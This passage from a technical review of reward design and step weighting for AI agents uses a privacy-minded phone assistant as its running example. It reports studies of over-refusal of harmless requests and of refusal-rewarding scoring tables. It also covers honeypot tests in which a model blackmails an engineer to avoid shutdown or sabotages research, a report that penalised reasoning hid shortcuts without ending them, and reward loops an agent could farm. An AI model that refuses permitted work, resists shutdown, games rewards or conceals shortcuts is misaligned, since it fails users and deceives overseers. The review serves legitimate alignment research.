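None of the studies in the rest of this section varied step weights alone, so they can't show how much step weights add to the problem. They do show when training teaches a purpose and when it teaches something that merely accompanies it.

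The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, worth 10, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to miss it and run to the end of the level. It still moved through the level competently but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*.

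The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. A large amount of training did not solve the problem either. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) used 200 million time steps and 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and its standard agent also learned the wrong goal.

As Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels, the agent missed it less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Its agent could find coins anywhere, although it had never seen one in the other 80%. This suggests that the phone assistant could learn more from a modest number of recordings in which careful users grant access than from thousands of further refusals, but a table that gives those recordings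 a weight of 0 would waste them.

An agent may also be able to learn the right goal without more labels. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* describes a second agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins, received no information about rewards there, and still went on to pursue the coin. This agent had an advantage over the standard one because it could learn from the new levels before the researchers judged its behaviour. A phone designer could similarly collect screens where refusing a permission breaks the task before asking users what they prefer.

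These agents learned from scratch, with no prior knowledge of what a coin was for. The results therefore support the claim that training can leave the goal undetermined, but do not answer the objection about pretrained models.

### Rules that count refusals as errors

In chat models, the familiar symptom of following a rule but missing its purpose is over-refusal, or declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal with detailed written rules. They broke good behaviour into short statements that a language model can judge true or false, such as "the reply contains threatening language". Each statement has a weight in the reward. They wrote the rules by hand but fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank sample replies in the right order.

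The rules depend on the request. Some requests call for a brief refusal, some for a sympathetic one (for example, when a user asks about suicide), and others for an answer. Mentioning the safety policy is undesirable in all three cases, but adding content beyond a brief refusal is a fault only when the request calls for one.

Mu and colleagues combined safety and willingness to answer harmless requests into a single score, the harmonic mean of the two rates. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. If neither model had written anything unsafe, these scores would mean that they refused about 6% and 15% of harmless requests.

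This result is evidence that written rules don't always lead to rule-tracking. It was probably good because the rules treated refusing an acceptable request as an error, just like answering a harmful one. A privacy table that only rewards refusals has no penalty for unnecessary ones. The designer could add a negative score for refusing a permission that the task needs, but something would then have to judge whether the task needs it. That is harder than recognising a permission dialog, and an unreliable judge would bring the problem back.

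The comparison is limited as evidence about agents because the weights applied to properties of a single reply, not to steps in a long run. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two models learned from different kinds of safety data.

### Training on actions and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues ran the closest test of whether demonstrating the right action is enough. They used *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give an AI system a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their tests.

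The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. The misbehavior rate fell only to 15%. They then added instructions to such scenarios, generated new replies, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still always declined in these replies, but it more often discussed its ethics and values. The best version of this training reduced the rate to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

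In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of honeypot-like training, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. Conversations about ethics were not enough without good advice. The rate was 19% without the last stage of data preparation, in which a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why.

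Training on honeypot-like cases improved the honeypot results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypot-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

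On a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Safety training seems to have made the good behaviour depend partly on the AI being the character called Claude. An agent's habit of protecting privacy could similarly come to depend on the layout of a permission dialog.

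Honeypot results also improved faster during training when the researchers added variety unrelated to the task. They added descriptions of unused tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety conversations.

These findings support teaching reasons along with actions, but applying them to step weights takes some caution. The experiments concerned serious ethical dilemmas and used models that are probably far more capable than a 3-billion-parameter phone agent. The replies with better reasoning may also have differed from the plain ones in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their results.

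Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) takes the same approach by explaining the company's intentions and the reasons for them. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, which is sensible. A designer may prefer an agent that always follows a rule if exceptions are very rare and a wrong exception would do serious harm. "Never send card details to a stranger" fits these conditions better than "always refuse location access".

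### How far the lesson carries

Other recent results disagree about how well alignment training generalises. Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgement from people who work with the models, not a controlled experiment, but it came seven months after the encouraging results of Kutasov and colleagues.

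Explaining values in documents does not always help either. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, could reduce blackmail from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found little difference between training on documents about aligned AI and on documents about misaligned AI in realistic chat and agent settings. The documents about misaligned AI did affect behaviour in situations close to their content, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. The two studies used different documents, models and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they suggest that the details of the training matter more than whether it includes reasons.

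There is also evidence that targeted training can work beyond the tests used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. One of the ten problems was privacy violation, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). But the agents worked with several benchmarks for each problem, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. A scoring table that rewards the same refusal in every errand lacks this variety.

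The most direct way to apply this work to the phone assistant would be to add reasons to the recordings. TIPO's planner already writes each step in words, so an annotator could add that the restaurant list works without the user's location. In a map app, the annotator would explain why the same user grants location access. Nobody appears to have tested adding reasons in combination with step weights.

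Adding "gives a privacy reason" to the scoring table would be riskier, because the reason would become another surface cue. In an October 2026 Google safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), penalizing a model's written reasoning changed what the model disclosed about its shortcuts more than it changed its use of them. A phone agent trained to give reasons for a score could likewise learn to write a convincing explanation for every refusal, including the one that leaves its user without directions.

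## Weights measured or learned instead of chosen

A scoring table gives every refusal the same score, whether or not it helped the user. The main alternative is to find out which steps mattered, either by replaying the task from intermediate steps or by estimating the weights from the preference data.

### Replaying failed runs

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, take the most direct approach. Their method, CSO, trains an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and reading files:

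1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the researchers keep only the failed runs.
2. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) proposes five other actions.
3. The same model scores the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65.
4. The agent restarts from the candidate step with the alternative action and finishes the task by itself.
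5. If the new run succeeds, the alternative and the original action become a preference pair for ordinary DPO.

In effect, a verified step has a weight of 1 and every other step 0. Both actions in a pair start from the same state, so the comparison needs no correction for one run being in a better position.

On 103 questions from GAIA, a test of multi-step research, CSO raised the agent's score from 35.9% to 49.5%. ETO, which compares whole runs, reached 38.9%, and the step-level method of Xiong and colleagues reached 44.6%, about five questions fewer than CSO. On a second test with 100 tasks, CSO raised the score from 23% to 29%, and the best competing method reached 25%.

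The replay accounts for much of the gain. When Li and colleagues trained on all 4,126 pairs that the judging model approved, without replaying any, the score was 43.6%. Replaying left 671 pairs and raised the score to 49.5%. Li and colleagues say that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of steps, but 671 is also 16% of 4,126, so that figure may be the share of approved pairs that passed the replay. If so, about five in six approved alternatives did not make the run succeed. This is a warning for anyone writing a scoring table, because the judging model could at least see the run it was judging, while a table's scores are set in advance.

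A failed replay doesn't prove that a step was unimportant, since the agent may have made an unrelated mistake later. A successful replay can also mislead, because the procedure has no control in which the agent replays its original action, so some flips from failure to success may be luck. Suppose the agent would succeed 30% of the time from a certain step whatever it did there. If the judge approves all five alternatives, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, in which case the agent will learn to prefer an action no better than its own.

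CSO also depends on the stronger model for better actions, as well as for finding the steps. When both actions in each pair came from the agent itself, the score was only 42.7%, so part of the gain comes from copying those better actions. CSO requires a modest amount of extra computing. It uses about 168 million tokens per round of data collection, compared with 141 million for scoring every step without replays and 212 million for ETO.

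### Finding the step that changed the odds

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, look for critical steps in written solutions to reasoning problems, not in agents' runs. They split a solution into steps and have the model finish it four times from each one. If Q_i is the share of correct answers after step i, the estimated advantage of that step is

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

A step that raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 75% has an advantage of 0.5. The step with the highest advantage is the critical one, and the model generates new solutions from that step. DPO then trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect continuation. Both contain the critical step, so the comparison teaches the model what to do after it, not whether to take it.

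GPO improved all 35 combinations of five training algorithms and seven test sets. For example, it raised DPO's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 82.4% to 86.8%. A control with PPO shows that the choice of step matters. Restarting from a random step gave 79.9% on MATH, close to the 79.6% of plain PPO, while restarting from the estimated critical step gave 87.9%.

Measuring the weights introduces a new error, noise. If a solution has twenty steps that make no difference and the chance of success is 50% throughout, then with four attempts per step, at least one step will usually appear to raise the chance by 50 points, and GPO picks whichever step looks best. More attempts help, though Yu and colleagues found little further gain beyond twelve. Even with four, GPO made PPO training take about 1.9 times as long.

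They also asked 50 students to pick the most critical step in each of five solutions from four options, one chosen by GPO and three at random. Between 44% and 88% picked GPO's step, depending on the problem, compared with 25% expected from guessing. People can therefore often recognise a critical step in a finished solution. Writing a scoring table is harder, because the designer must identify critical steps by type before any run exists.

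### Estimating weights from the preference pairs

Replaying requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Several methods avoid this by estimating weights from the preference pairs alone. They are designed for single responses and weight each token, but a designer could add up or average the token weights within each of an agent's steps.

An early example is TIS-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*. In its most successful version, the researchers first train one copy of the model with DPO and another with the labels swapped, so that the second copy learns to prefer the rejected responses. If the first copy, π⁺, finds a token much likelier than the second, π⁻, does, the token probably contributes to a good response. Its weight is

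$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\mu\,\text{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t)}{\pi^-(y_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

where both probabilities depend on the text so far and clamping limits extreme values. The researchers set μ to 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. Weights in a preferred response therefore range from 0.61 to 4.48, and those in a rejected response from 0.22 to 1.65. A third copy of the model then trains with these fixed weights.

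The two contrasting copies introduce a new error. They learn whatever separates preferred from rejected responses, including incidental features such as length or politeness, and the weights then emphasise those features again.

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTPO, which sets token weights by comparing the two responses. It represents each token by the model's internal activity, then matches the tokens of one response to those of the other so that the total dissimilarity between matched tokens is as small as possible. Tokens with a close counterpart get larger weights, on the theory that content found in both responses is likely to address the question. This can go wrong when the important difference appears in only one response. For example, if an agent logs out after one run of a phone errand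 but not after a careless run, the logout would tend to get a small weight.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, do almost the reverse. They start from the problem that DPO penalises every token of a rejected response, including the correct ones. For each rejected token, they calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make it likelier, and compare this direction with the changes that would make preferred responses likelier. If s_t measures the agreement between the two, the weight is

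$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right)$$

A rejected token that resembles preferred behaviour gets a smaller penalty. For the phone assistant, this could reduce the penalty for booking the table in the careless run. The weights always lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so no token is ignored, as one with a score of 0 would be in TIPO.

GAW-PO calculates its weights once, from the model before preference training, so they may become outdated as the model changes. It measures the agreement in a reduced set of parameters to save computing time, but calculating the weights still took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run. Later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

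### How much the estimates contribute

All three methods change the overall strength of training as well as its distribution over tokens. The fairest way to test the estimates is therefore to compare them with equal or random weights. The scores below come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Measure | Equal weights | Random weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
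| TIS-DPO | Safe responses | 74.9% | 21% | 96.7% |
| OTPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 52.6 | – | 53.4 |
| GAW-PO | Average of 11 tests | 45.7 | 44.5 | 47.8 |

The TIS-DPO result is impressive, but its random control may exaggerate the danger of bad weights. Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between the clamping limits of −0.5 and 1.5. If they used these numbers directly, about a quarter of the weights were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction.

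Most of OTPO's improvement over plain DPO comes from giving both responses the same total weight. Plain DPO scored 48.1. Equal totals, spread evenly over each response's tokens, raised the score to 52.6, and the optimal-transport calculation added only 0.8.

The equal weights in the GAW-PO row have the same average as the estimated ones. They scored 45.7 with β = 0.002, where plain DPO lost almost all of its performance, so lowering the penalty on rejected responses already helped a lot. Estimating the weights added 2.1 points, more than half of which came from one coding test. The estimates do seem useful, but mainly where rejected responses contain a lot of good material.

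Dutulescu and colleagues also compared several methods on the same 209,000 preference pairs. The average scores were 41.0 for DPO, 41.3 for TIS-DPO and 42.0 for GAW-PO, while two other ways of estimating token weights scored slightly below DPO. GAW-PO was trained at five times DPO's learning rate, which could explain some of its lead. With equal learning rates, its best score was still higher than DPO's best across seven values of β.

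### Learning a reward for each step

An agent can learn step rewards during online training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* as a replacement for handcrafted step labels, which they call "costly, biased, and vulnerable to reward hacking". This criticism of earlier work comes from their introduction, not their experiments, but it is consistent with the examples of proxy gaming with hand-written rewards.

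Their method, iStar, alternates between two models. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and a program or another model judges the outcomes. The better and worse attempts form pairs, which train a reward model π_φ with a DPO loss on whole runs. The reward for a step is the log-ratio between this model and the agent's previous policy:

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

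Here h_t is the history up to step t. The method standardises these rewards across all steps in the group of attempts and adds them to the usual credit for the outcome. For an ideal policy, the DPO log-ratio is an advantage. iStar uses it as one by crediting each action with its own log-ratio, not the sum of all later ones. This avoids the errors that build up when an agent collects estimated advantages as rewards.

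Liu and colleagues report that iStar outperformed the other methods they compared on WebShop and a box-pushing puzzle. In SOTOPIA, a simulation of social conversations, iStar improved goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to itself and 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. No program can verify success in such conversations, so these gains suggest that the method can work when a model judges the outcome. However, any bias in that judgement can carry over to every step. If the judge gives higher scores to long, polite conversations, the reward model will learn to reward the steps that produce them.

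An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), claims that these rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and so leave the best policies unchanged. The proof assumes a perfectly trained reward model, but the real one is still learning from each batch of runs. The 2026 paper makes the narrower, more defensible claim that the loss produces a step reward learned from preferences between runs.

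### Potentials from groups of attempts

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates a potential for each state without training another model. It addresses a weakness of GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same screen by how their runs ended. If two runs fail, GiGPO gives both actions the same credit, even if one was useful and the other was a mistake.

In PGPO, the potential Φ(s) is the average final reward of all attempts that pass through state s, with later rewards discounted. The credit for an action depends on the change in potential:

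$$\delta_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose eight attempts at a booking all pass through the restaurant list and four succeed, so the list has a potential of 0.5 if we ignore discounting. Four attempts reach the payment page and three of them succeed, so its potential is 0.75. Moving from the list to the payment page therefore raises the potential by 0.25, even in the attempt that later failed. PGPO standardises these changes among actions taken from the same screen and adds them to GiGPO's comparison of outcomes.

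With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PGPO succeeded on 75.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.5% for GiGPO and 71.5% for the more recent HGPO. On ALFWorld, it beat HGPO by only 0.3 points on familiar tasks and scored 1.4 points lower on unfamiliar ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PGPO did slightly worse than both other methods on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The potentials seem most useful in WebShop, but two environments are not enough to determine why.

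The gain also depends on a weight the researchers chose by hand. They multiply the credit from potentials by the square of the task's failure rate, so it counts most on hard tasks. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, comparing outcomes alone gave 89.7%. Adding the potentials lowered the score to 87.6% without this weight and raised it to 93.0% with it. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that their credits preserve the best policies, as a fixed potential in the reward would.

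PGPO can introduce a new error when it decides which states are the same. It groups states by the exact text of the current observation, which works in simple simulations. On a phone, two screens can be identical even though the permissions differ. PGPO would give both situations the same potential, so the agent would get no credit for having refused access earlier.

### Comparing groups of actions

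In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao and colleagues suggest training on units larger than a single step but smaller than a whole run. Their method, hierarchical preference learning, divides an expert run into groups of actions that each complete a subtask and generates a worse alternative for each group. It then trains with DPO on groups, single steps and whole runs together. Training starts with short groups and clear differences, then moves to longer groups and closer comparisons. Gao and colleagues report better results than existing methods on three agent benchmarks.

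Comparing groups of actions would suit the phone assistant's privacy check, because it credits both opening the permissions dialog and refusing access. But deciding where a group begins and ends is difficult. If a boundary falls between the two actions, opening the dialog looks useless on its own.

### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

A designer does not have to choose between a fixed table and no table. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), Yujing Hu and colleagues keep the designer's bonus f but learn how much of it to use. The agent trains on

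$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

where r is the task's own reward and z_φ is a learned weight. There are two levels of training. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the combined reward. At the upper level, the method adjusts z_φ so that the resulting agent earns more of the task's own reward. In simulated control tasks, it learned to use helpful bonuses and to ignore harmful ones, or even reverse them.

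This works well if the bonus is only a learning aid, but not if it represents a value that the task's reward omits. The phone assistant's privacy checks take extra steps and don't help with the booking, so optimizing the upper level would tend to shrink or reverse a bonus for them.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as a clue to what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, and that the choice says less about situations the designer did not consider. If w is a possible true preference, w̃ the reward that the designer wrote, and M the training environment, then

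$$P(\tilde w \mid w, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,U_w(\tilde w, M)\big)$$

where U_w is the value, under the true preference, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. Here β describes how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible preference. In the best-known demonstration, the designer writes a reward for a grid world without lava. When lava appears later, the agent cannot tell whether it is harmful and plans a route around it.

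Suppose the phone designer scores refusals highly after considering only restaurant apps that work without the user's location. The table then fits a user who never shares their location and one who shares it when an app needs it equally well. When a map app asks for the location, a cautious agent would recognise that it doesn't know which kind of user it has, and could ask. If the designer had also considered map apps and kept the same score, the table would be stronger evidence that the user never wants to share their location.

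The method requires someone to specify the possible preferences and how designers make mistakes. If the list leaves out the user's real preference, the method cannot find it, however much evidence it has. It also has to work out what behaviour each possible reward would produce, which is feasible in a small grid world but takes a great deal of compute for a language-model agent.

### Preferences about how a task is done

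The methods that measure success would not detect that the phone assistant's user cares about the location request. In the recordings by Lin and colleagues, the careful run and the careless run both complete the errand. CSO would have nothing to replay because neither run failed. If the agent always succeeds, GPO would give every step an advantage of zero, and PGPO's failure rate would also be zero.

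A designer can sometimes fix this by changing the definition of success. The mock apps built by Tang and colleagues record which personal details an agent enters, so a run could count as successful only if it completes the booking and shares nothing unnecessary. CSO could then replay the run from the form where the agent entered a home address, and check whether leaving the field blank turns failure into success. The designer still makes a value judgement, but about the outcome, not each action. This approach requires apps that log such details and can return to an earlier state. A real app may do neither, and replaying a real booking could create a duplicate reservation.

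TIS-DPO, OTPO, GAW-PO and iStar can avoid the problem because they need only a judgement of which run is better. But they can't recover a distinction that is missing from those judgements. If refusing location access and logging out always occur together, the weights estimated for the two actions may differ only because one is easier for the model to learn. Small datasets make this worse. Lin and colleagues had 151 errands, while GAW-PO's weights came from 209,000 pairs.

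The case for hand-specified weights is strongest when they reflect a user's stated priorities. A user may say that hiding their location matters far more than logging out, and a designer can enter that priority in a table of weights without collecting thousands of new recordings. The case is much weaker when the designer is only guessing which steps lead to a successful booking, because the designer can test that guess with replays.

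Direct comparisons of hand-set and estimated weights on the same data are limited. For preference pairs, the closest is in the OTPO paper, which compares OTPO with simple rules that reduce the weight of longer responses. Li and colleagues found that OTPO beat the best of these rules by 0.2 to 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 across four combinations of model and dataset, and by 8.6 points on a summarisation task. For agents, the 2025 version of the iStar paper reports that step penalties supplied by the environment brought only modest gains. Neither comparison involves a scoring table like TIPO's, where the weights express what a user values. Testing that case would require training the same agent on the same recordings, once with each kind of weight, and having users judge the results.

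## Choosing and testing weights by hand

Nobody seems to have studied how designers choose the numbers in a scoring table for a language-model agent. The closest evidence comes from people who write reward functions, since they also have to turn an idea of good behaviour into a few numbers.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It becomes thirsty at random and can't eat while thirsty. The participants chose four rewards,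 one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough, because all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards for something else, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid.

The main cause was a habit that also comes naturally when filling in a scoring table. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was on its own. One of them chose these rewards:

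| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, although each number looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns 0.3 on most steps, while one that looks for food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it returns to the water. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

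Weights chosen by trial and error can also end up suited to only one training set-up. Booth and colleagues trained a simple agent with each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agent avoided hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.07, where 1 means the same order). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Some of the change in ranking is probably noise, since many of the functions may be about equally good and each had only ten training runs. But the largest differences held up over 1,000 further runs. With one function, the agent spent about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

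The participants' choices are weaker evidence of overfitting. Of 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had rejected an alternative that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. But an alternative counted as better if it averaged as few as four more steps without hunger per episode. All of this evidence also comes from one grid world. Still, a designer who borrows a published scoring table should expect to test it again with a new model or a new β.

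### The crash risk that driving rewards accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten of their reward functions in detail. For nine of these, they could compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher total reward.

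They also worked out how much crash risk each function would accept. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. Driving then has the same expected reward as staying parked if 90% of trips succeed, so this function favours driving even when almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. In general, if outcome B is certain and a gamble leads to the better outcome C with probability p and to the worse outcome A otherwise, the point of indifference satisfies

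$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

where G is the total reward. None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the most cautious would have accepted a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing game and the figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

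A designer could object that a realistic crash penalty would teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues take this seriously, but suggest using a low penalty only temporarily, as a learning aid, and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Eight papers in the detailed group clearly used shaping rewards, but none said which rewards were aids and which described the goal. All eight teams that explained their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research paid too little attention to reward design.

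### How much the size of a weight matters

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) provide the best test of rescaled weights in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, adding rewards for an upright body, a target height and well-aligned legs. They gave these rewards either directly at every step or as potentials, which reward only improvement, then varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value.

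Performance changed far less with the potentials. When a direct reward was too large, the robot ran worse in order to collect it, especially the reward for staying upright, since a runner's body leans and sways. With tuned weights, the potentials sped up learning only marginally, but they roughly halved the variance between ten training runs (0.95 against 1.91). Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the potentials because this made training more stable. The exact guarantee therefore doesn't apply, but their result shows that potentials tolerate rescaling in practice.

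Tolerance is not always what a designer wants. With a target height of 0.60 metres, the robot with direct rewards averaged 0.596 metres and the one with potentials averaged 0.639. The direct reward was better if the designer really wanted 0.60 metres, but the potential was better if the target was only a hint, because it let the robot find a height that suited it.

Hand-tuned bonuses can also help in one task and hurt in another. In Wang and colleagues' grid-world experiments, these bonuses raised the success rate from 2.3% to 100% on a task with a key and a door, but lowered it from 27.2% to 17.7% on a task that only required navigating four rooms. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, the success rate was very sensitive to the bonus's size. On a smaller key-and-door task, agents succeeded 100% of the time with a coefficient of 0.01 but 14.8% of the time with 0.1.

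Tests on language models give mixed results. *SCRIBE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a reward that combined process and outcome, with weights summing to 1. With process weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the model scored 33.3, 51.3, 36.1 and 29.9 on a tool-use test. *ProSR* (2026), which trained a model to reason about images, halved and doubled the weights of two shaping terms, and the average score stayed between 68.5 and 69.3. The range of weights may explain the difference, since the shaping weights in *ProSR* never exceeded 0.2, while a process weight of 0.7 in *SCRIBE* left only 0.3 for the outcome.

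A larger weight can harm the quality it is meant to improve. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model learned to turn written descriptions into formal process models, with separate rewards for syntax, meaning and practical usefulness. It scored 0.926 on syntax with equal weights, but 0.662 when syntax counted three times as much as each of the others. The paper suggests that the unequal weights gave the model less information to learn from. The weights applied to qualities of a finished output, not to steps, but the result is a good reason to train an equal-weight version before trusting unequal weights.

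Short trials can mislead too. *HIPIF* (2026) tried different penalties for a household-task agent. A penalty of 0.2 gave better early results than 0.1 but made later training fluctuate, so a designer who stopped early would have picked the wrong one. Differences of a few points may also be noise. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026), the default setting scored 93.7 ± 4.1 on household tasks over three runs, but every other setting was run only once. The paper calls those results suggestive.

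### Reading a table as a list of prices

A designer can find many of these problems before training anything. Suppose the phone assistant's designer plans to add these invented scores to its reward:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete the errand | 10 |
| Refuse a location request | 4 |
| Turn off tracking | 3 |
| Log out at the end | 1 |
| Enter an optional personal detail | −2 |
| Anything else | 0 |

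The scores for any two steps set an exchange rate between them. In this table, one refusal is worth four logouts. It also makes up for giving two optional details, so an agent that refuses location access but gives the app the user's birthday and phone number gets the same score as one that grants access and gives neither. Three refusals score more than completing the errand. A user can judge whether these trades are acceptable without knowing anything about training.

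The indifference formula also applies here. Suppose refusing location access might make the errand fail. Granting access and finishing scores 10. Refusing scores 14 if the errand still succeeds and 4 if it fails, so the two choices have equal expected scores when 14p + 4(1 − p) = 10, which gives p = 0.6. Refusing therefore has the higher expected score even with a 39% chance of ending up without a booking. If the user would accept only a 5% chance, the refusal itself should score 0.5 instead of 4.

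Reading the weights as exchange rates predicts the agent's behaviour only if the scores are used as rewards. If the scores are used in a preference loss, the exchange rates show whether the weight table matches the user's priorities, but not what the agent will do. Users' answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from how they would react to an actual lost booking.

### Searching for paid loops

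The next check is to list the action sequences that return the app to an earlier state and add up the scores in each one. Turning tracking on scores 0 and turning it off scores 3, so an agent can earn 3 points each time it repeats the pair. If an app asks for the location again after every refusal, each refusal earns another 4.

Lowering the refusal score to 0.5 still lets the agent gain points from that loop, only more slowly, so the loop still needs a cap or a penalty for granting access. Scoring −3 for turning tracking on brings the tracking loop's net score to zero.

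This search can only find loops through states and actions that the designer has thought of. Knox and colleagues suggest a further check after the agent has had some training. The designer takes a run with suspicious behaviour, changes it just enough to remove the behaviour, and compares the total rewards of the two versions. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole.

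### Comparing the table's order with the user's

Watching a trained agent is not enough to show that its reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent whose reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent chooses correctly when A is available, but when it isn't, the agent picks C, the user's last choice. On a phone, A could be refusing location access, B sharing an approximate location and C sharing an exact one. The mistake would appear only in an app that requires at least an approximate location.

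The designer should therefore compare whole orderings, using runs that played no part in setting the scores. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

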